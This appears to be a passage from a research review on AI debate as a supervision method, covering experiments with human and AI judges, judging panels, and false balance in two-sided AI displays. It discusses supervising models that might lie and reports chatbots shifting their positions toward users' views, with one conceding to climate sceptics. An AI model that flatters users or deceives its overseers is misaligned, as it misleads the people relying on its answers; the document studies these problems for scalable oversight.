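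Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people have only weak beliefs. Their experiments with 507 people, published in October 2026, covered ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. For example, a judge who believed that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft would probably also believe that the United States only funded exploratory research on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, instead of restricting an existing market.

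Each person chose between two such statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for a different statement, and then chose again. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words and had no information about the person's beliefs. People in a comparison group instead questioned a single adviser who argued for an assigned statement.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
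| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The only statistically significant change is the gain in the first row (p = 0.028). The single adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate. The second row shows whether a debate changes the wider belief as well as the answer to one question. That result is encouraging but could be due to chance.

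The gain of 16 points probably overstates the effect. People in the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing again at random would have raised their accuracy by about nine points. The percentages correspond to 92 people, 53 of whom were right after the debate. If all 92 had guessed, the result would be at least that far from half, in either direction, about one time in six.

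People in two other groups also read a debate and judged it alone before discussing it, so combining all three groups gives a better estimate. Across the three, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. This improvement is smaller than the headline figure, but it comes from more than 300 people and is harder to explain by luck.

People who were less confident beforehand improved by about four points more than confident people. This fits the idea that a weak leaning is easier to overcome, but the difference was not significant. Confidence after the debate was more informative, as judges who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same analysis.

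The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them, and some are imprecise. For example, one statement counted as true is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, but the ban applied to flights over land, and Concorde kept flying to New York. A well-informed judge could reject such a statement for good reasons and still be marked wrong.

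### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Recchia and colleagues report that showing both sides gave no overall advantage, while Carro and colleagues report that debate corrects people's judgments. Accuracy rose by about 16 points in both experiments, from 55% to 71% in one and from 41.3% to 57.6% in the other, but the researchers compared these results with different things, which is the main reason their conclusions differ.

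Recchia and colleagues compared people who read both arguments with people who had the same chat without them. They also compared participants with the model, which was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 71% of the time on average, so they would have done slightly better by always believing the model. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers with those they had given before the debate and with those given under consultancy, where always believing the adviser gives the right answer only half the time.

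Debate would look less impressive in the newer experiment if compared with an AI's plain answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, chose the right statement about 85% of the time without reading any debate, so people who asked it would have done far better than people who read the arguments. This comparison matters less if the purpose is to supervise a model that might lie, since that model's plain answer would be of little use.

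The judges also had different leanings to overcome. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people could press a button to ask the model the original question, so most probably knew its answer when they made their final choice. Judges in the newer debates saw two copies of one model argue opposite sides and couldn't tell which statement it would choose by itself, so they could lean only towards their own belief. The researchers had picked subjects on which that belief was likely to be weak.

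The strength of belief may also explain why Carro and colleagues found larger gains than Rahman and colleagues did with COVID-19 and climate change, although their judges also started from a lower level. The arguments also differed, because GPT-4, a 2023 model, wrote one text for each side and neither text answered the other, while Claude Opus 4.5 had three turns to respond. No experiment has varied the strength of belief, knowledge of the AI's answer and the number of turns separately, so we don't know how much each contributed.

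### AI judges with a belief in their instructions

Developers who train models through debate would mostly use AI judges, because people are too slow. To test whether debate corrects such judges, Carro and colleagues wrote a true or false general belief into the judges' instructions. A false belief might be that nobody has built a working quantum computer.

Much like the students in 1979, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it started with after seeing arguments for both sides. Debates raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when its instructions contained a true belief, and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when they contained a false one. With a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell further, from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

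A single adviser had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the model held a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it held a false one. The adviser argued for the wrong statement half the time, so a judge that partly follows it corrects some mistakes and introduces others, with little effect on overall accuracy.

These results may reflect instruction-following more than bias. Each judge had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that sticks to a false belief may be prioritizing the first instruction over the second.

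The results were still mixed when the models had no assigned belief. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

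The commercial models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could add little. This is probably why they gained less than Khan and colleagues' AI judges, which could not see the story and had to get the facts from the debaters. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges with humanlike personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without a persona. Studies that use different models and assign beliefs differently can evidently reach opposite conclusions about whether AI judges are open to correction.

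### Panels of judges

If individual judges lean in different directions, combining their judgments may cancel out some of the bias. Carro and colleagues found that human accuracy was highest when they combined several people's judgments after a debate. A simple majority vote raised accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, about the same gain as with the confidence-weighted votes described earlier.

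Much of that large gain comes from majority voting, which pushes accuracy further from 50% in whichever direction it already lies. Three independent judges who are each right 47% of the time reach the right majority about 46% of the time, while three who are each right 61% of the time reach it about 66% of the time. The panels' results were close to the first figure before the debates and the second figure after them. The debates improve the individual judgments, and voting then magnifies the improvement.

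Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. In groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator, 63.0% of members were right before a discussion of three to ten minutes and 62.2% were right afterwards. When people instead discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase could be due to chance.

Among AI judges, discussion mostly moved the minority towards the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, two members were given one belief in their instructions and the third was given the opposite belief. Members in the minority after the debate changed their answer in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for members of the majority. When the panel had to agree on an answer, the minority gave way in 53.8% of cases. Requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, partly because some panels that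 started with a correct majority ended up with the wrong answer.

In three-member panels of different models, members in the minority changed a wrong answer in 25.8% of cases and gave up a right one in 18.7%. In panels of copies of one model, these rates were nearly reversed. The mixed panels' members also had different demographic personas, so the difference may not come from using different models. The researchers did not test voting in mixed panels.

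Under the leaning formula, a panel's composition can matter more than its size. Suppose three people judge a pair of texts independently, each with a leaning of one standard deviation, and the evidence is equally likely to favor either side. If all three lean the same way, their majority is right 67% of the time on average, slightly less often than a single reader with no leaning. If two lean one way and one leans the other, the majority is right 74% of the time. The real benefit would be smaller, because people who read the same two texts will make some of the same mistakes. To get this benefit, whoever assembles the panel has to find out what its members believe before they read the arguments.

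## When two sides make a settled question look open

Paired arguments can also mislead readers who lean neither way, because the layout makes the question look open. Media critics call it false balance to give two sides equal room when the evidence strongly favors one. Most of the research is about news coverage of climate change and vaccines, but an AI system that argues both sides produces the same layout.

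### Why equal space looks like equal support

Suppose 97 of 100 studies support a claim and 3 contradict it. If a two-sided display gives each side one paragraph citing one study, the reader can't tell from the screen that far more studies support the claim than contradict it. A reader who takes equal space as a sign of equal support will think the evidence is evenly split.

Readers can often sensibly treat the presence of two sides as a sign that a question is open. Suppose 20 questions in 100 are open, and a careful writer presents two sides for all 20 of them but for only 8 of the 80 settled ones. When this writer presents two sides, the chance that the question is open is 20 in 28, or 71%. If a system presents two sides for all 100 questions, the chance stays at 20%. Someone who reads the system's output as they would read the writer's will mistake many settled questions for open ones.

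Like this system, paired explanations and debates with assigned sides give each side about the same space, however clear the evidence is. That may be one reason why readers of paired texts in the fact-checking experiment rejected more of ChatGPT's correct answers than readers of the one-sided explanation did. Si and colleagues don't report how open each question seemed to readers, so other explanations are possible, such as the difficulty of choosing between two confidently written texts.

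### Climate coverage and what readers made of it

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), the best-known study of false balance, sampled 636 of the 3,543 news articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published from 1988 to 2002. Of the sampled articles, 340 discussed whether humans contribute to the warming.

| Treatment of the human contribution | Share of articles |
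|---|---|
| Only the view that humans contribute | 6% |
| Both sides, with emphasis on the human contribution | 35% |
| Roughly equal attention to both sides | 53% |
| Both sides, with emphasis on doubt | 6% |

Boykoff and Boykoff thought the articles in the second row came closest to the science, so they were not asking newspapers to drop the other side. They also cite the explanation that reporters quote both sides because they often lack the time or expertise to check a claim. A person who asks an AI for the case for and against its answer often lacks the time or expertise too.

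The study measured what newspapers printed, not what readers believed. A 2005 Inkstain blog post, *The Media and Climate Change*, objected that surveys showed Americans already accepted the scientific consensus. But people can know that a consensus exists and still badly underestimate it. In later surveys cited in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017), people estimated that 57% to 67% of climate scientists agreed, when about 97% do.

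Experiments can test whether balance causes such underestimates. In three experiments reported in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016), people estimated a website's overall score, from 0 to 100, for ten unnamed films. Critics had largely praised five of them and were divided or lukewarm about the other five. To make the test hard, Koehler showed everyone exactly how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative. Some people also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and knew how Koehler had chosen them.

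People who read the two excerpts distinguished less sharply between the praised films and the others than people who saw only the count, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The shift was small in points on the scale. In the first experiment, people who read the excerpts gave the praised films an average of 88.4, compared with 90.0 from people who saw only the count. The effect was largest in the experiment that made people pay attention to each excerpt by having them rate it before estimating the score. Someone using paired AI texts to check an answer has to pay that kind of attention too.

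Koehler then showed each of 393 people one of four statements about economics, along with the percentage of a panel of leading economists who agreed with it. On the carbon tax statement, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed. On the minimum wage statement, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed. Adding one comment from each side clearly lowered the agreement people perceived among economists on the two high-consensus statements, but made little difference on the two divided ones. People who read the comments were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the high-consensus statements to guide government policy. The effect on perceived agreement was small (partial η² = 0.028, or about 3% of the variation that other factors left unexplained).

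Koehler suggests that two opposing comments may lead people to treat the question as evenly split and move their estimates towards the middle. If a reader gives the count 80% of the weight and an even split 20%, their estimate falls from 93% to 84% for the carbon tax but rises only from 38% to 40% for the minimum wage. People may also fail to allow for the fact that Koehler picked the dissenter for dissenting, or the conflict may make them feel unsure. Koehler expects that a video of two experts debating would distort perceptions more than written comments do, but did not test this.

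### Experts' views and readers' own beliefs

Koehler mainly measured what people thought experts believed, and false balance may affect that more than it affects people's own beliefs. Cook and colleagues had 714 Americans estimate the share of climate scientists who agree that humans cause global warming. Most of them first read a mock news article that set mainstream scientists against contrarian ones.

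| What people read | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
| Balanced article | 63.5% |
| Warning about false balance, then the article | 70.0% |
| Statement of the 97% consensus, then the article | 86.1% |
| Both the warning and the statement, then the article | 83.9% |

The article alone lowered the estimate by 5.4 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). It did not significantly change people's own acceptance of climate change, their trust in scientists or their support for climate policies. People who read the article and had also just read that 97% of scientists agree gave an average estimate of 86.1%. No group read that figure without the article, so it's unclear whether the article lowered their estimate or they never fully believed the figure.

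Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments in which people saw contrarian views about climate change, either alone or beside the consensus view. In both cases, the contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. The drop disappeared when people then read a statement of which view the evidence supports, and some of their beliefs moved towards the scientific view. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), Imundo and Rapp think such statements could let journalists include fringe voices without making a consensus look controversial.

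Repetition may add to the problem. *'Fuel to the fire'*, a news item from the Australian National University, describes research in which claims sceptical of climate science seemed truer to people when repeated. More than 90% of the participants accepted climate science, and the effect appeared even when they could tell that a claim supported the other side. The supporting text about Joe Torre also repeats the false claim that he ranks third. But true claims also seemed truer when repeated, so a pair of arguments that states each side equally often may not favor the false one.

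### Objections that get an answer

Research on persuasion shows that it matters whether anyone answers the opposing point. An article arguing that humans are warming the planet might mention that the sun's output varies, then either leave that point unanswered or add that the sun has not grown brighter in recent decades.

O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, which PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* summarises, combined 107 studies with 20,111 participants. Outside advertising, people found messages that raised and refuted an objection more persuasive and more credible than one-sided messages, while messages that left the objection standing were less persuasive and no more credible. An earlier experiment, *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990), found the same ranking of the three types in persuasiveness across 17 different messages. Such differences tend to be small on average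 and vary between messages.

In paired explanations, neither text rebuts the other. If the persuasion results carry over, the true side will lose some support to the text for the false side that a reply could have kept. A debate allows that reply, but it also lets the false side respond.

*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) measured how much a reply helps when only the true side gets to reply. In three experiments, 887 people, mostly students in Germany, read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television discussion. A speaker who attacked the vaccine made people less willing to get it, but the drop was smaller when an advocate of the science answered.

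But answered objections do not help a reader check an AI answer. The studies in the meta-analysis measured persuasion, not accuracy, and a model defending a wrong answer can also raise a weak objection and refute it. Such an explanation may look two-sided while making a one-sided case more persuasive.

### What chatbots do with settled questions

By default, chatbots seem to avoid false balance on the best-known settled questions. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with AI systems from six developers. A scripted user revealed a political view over several turns, asked a direct question and then pressed twice for an answer. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept their position whatever the user believed. The exception, Grok, conceded the most to climate sceptics. The most common kind of answer on climate change stated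 the scientific consensus as fact.

On abortion, OpenAI's GPT declined to take a position in only 7% of its answers, while the other five systems declined in 76% to 100%. Timoneda counts an answer as declining if it describes both sides without endorsing either. Google's Gemma declined in all 900 of its answers, typically after a long account of both sides. Yet all six systems gave an opinion about pineapple on pizza, which Timoneda takes as evidence that they hold back on politics because of a policy, not because they are unable to give opinions.

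In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested directly for false balance by asking three small, older open models about climate change, vaccines and evolution while varying how much doubt the user expressed. None of the models responded by treating the two sides as equal. Meta's Llama used about three times as much language asserting the climate consensus with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one. But Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened slightly when the user was sceptical. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate, its factual statements weakened while its rebuttals of myths grew stronger.

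Models don't always answer yes or no on contested topics, even when told to. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), models given such instructions gave balanced answers between 0% and 11% of the time, mainly on abortion and LGBT rights.

Developers already sort questions into those with a right answer and those with several legitimate views. OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior as a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a "constitution". Timoneda points out that writing such rules means deciding which questions are matters of opinion and whose views deserve consideration. Developers disclose only part of how they apply the rules, so outsiders usually can't tell whether an answer reflects training, hidden instructions or a filter. The behavior can also change with a new release. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservative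 ones.

Instructing a model to argue both sides overrides this sorting. A model that would otherwise state the climate consensus as fact then has to write an equally long case against it. So in a checking tool, the designer's instructions are a more likely source of false balance than the model's default behavior.

### Remedies that bring back the AI's verdict

News organizations have settled on telling audiences which side the evidence supports, as in the guidance Koehler cites from the BBC and NPR, the American public radio network. An AI display could do the same, or it could shorten the weaker case, leave it out, or show it only when the AI is unsure. All of these options require someone to judge which side is stronger. If the AI makes that judgment, the reader is again relying on the verdict that the two cases were supposed to help them check.

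A line above the texts could state that 97 of 100 studies support the claim. Experiments by Cook and colleagues and by Imundo and Rapp suggest that this would help, though Koehler's suggest that it would not remove the effect entirely. Presentation seems to matter, since Koehler mentions an experiment in which a figure about vaccines and autism worked better next to a photograph of scientists who held the majority view. The effect of such statements on people's own beliefs is less certain. Rode et al. (2021) note that some studies found consensus messages increased belief in global warming, while others found no effect.

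Researchers have counted studies and surveyed experts on climate change, so a reader can check the figure without trusting the AI. No such count exists for Monica's car or a new physics problem. The AI would have to estimate the figure itself, so "97 to 3 in favor" would be its own answer with a confidence score.

Making each side's length proportional to its strength can leave the weaker side too short to state an objection. The two texts about Neptune total about 160 words, so a 97-to-3 split would give one side about 155 words and the other 5. The length needed to explain a point also has little to do with its strength. Boykoff and Boykoff note that new and complex ideas take longer to explain than familiar ones, so even equal time favors ideas that are easy to understand. A reader who knows the rule can also see the AI's verdict from the lengths alone.

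Schmid and colleagues tested a related idea by changing the number of speakers on each side. Some people watched three advocates of the science and three opponents, and others watched five advocates and one opponent. In the third experiment, all six guests spoke, but the total amount of argument stayed the same. The table shows how much this change and two others each limited the drop in people's intention to get vaccinated.

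| Change to the discussion | Second experiment (partial η²) | Third experiment (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|
| An advocate answers the opponent | 0.078 | 0.129 |
| Viewers first read a warning about false balance | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Five advocates against one opponent | below 0.001 | 0.006 |

An answer and a warning had statistically significant effects in both experiments, but a visible majority had no significant effect in either. Koehler suggests showing many comments in proportion to expert opinion. This might work better because readers would see the imbalance in the comments themselves, but it would require far more text than most people will read to check one answer.

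A model could also decline to argue for a side it considers false, as GPT-5.2 often did with conspiracy theories. This works well when the model is right, but when it is confidently wrong, the reader gets a one-sided explanation supporting the wrong answer.

If the display showed the second side only when the AI was unsure, as a careful writer would, readers would be right to take two sides as a sign of an open question. But readers would then see no opposing case when the AI was confident and wrong, as happened with one of the AI's eight mistakes in the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues. If the AI's confidence were a poorer guide to its accuracy, more of its mistakes would go unopposed.

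A general warning that equal space does not mean equal support avoids the circularity, because it can be the same for every question. In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, a warning brought the estimate of scientific agreement back to about the level of people who had read no article. But that warning described how the tobacco industry staged fake debates, which also gave people a reason to distrust the contrarians. Schmid and colleagues used a warning that only explained false balance, without saying whether the coming discussion was an example, and it had a small effect. Both experiments used topics on which the minority was wrong, so they can't show whether a warning would also make people dismiss a sound objection.

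### When the weaker case is right

Critics of these remedies worry about who decides that a question is closed. *Journalistic Balancing Act?*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, called Boykoff and Boykoff's argument "a case for censorship". Climate science is a poor example for this objection because the evidence is so strong, but experts have been wrong in other fields. Doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium was often responsible. A display that left out the minority view would have hidden the right answer.

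In the fact-checking experiment, the second text helped people with the claims that ChatGPT had misjudged, so dropping the weaker text removes that help. Such errors become rarer as the AI improves, but a model can't show the second text only for them, because when it is confidently wrong about a question, it will also classify that question as settled.

Koehler ends by suggesting that balance may matter more than ever when people can choose news that confirms their views. Chatbots can create a similar problem within a single conversation. When the systems in Timoneda's study did take a position on abortion, five of the six shifted it towards the user's. Showing the other side could help there, because the user might otherwise hear only agreement, and abortion has no settled answer that showing both sides could distort.

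A count of studies can also understate or overstate the strength of the evidence. If 100 studies are independent and each has a 60% chance of reaching the right conclusion, a split of 97 to 3 makes the majority view almost certain, rather than 97% likely. But if all 97 rely on the same faulty data, they provide little more evidence than one study. The reader therefore needs to know where the evidence came from as well as how much there is. If the AI might be lying, the reader can't rely on its account of the weight of evidence, so the count has to come from a source the AI doesn't control.
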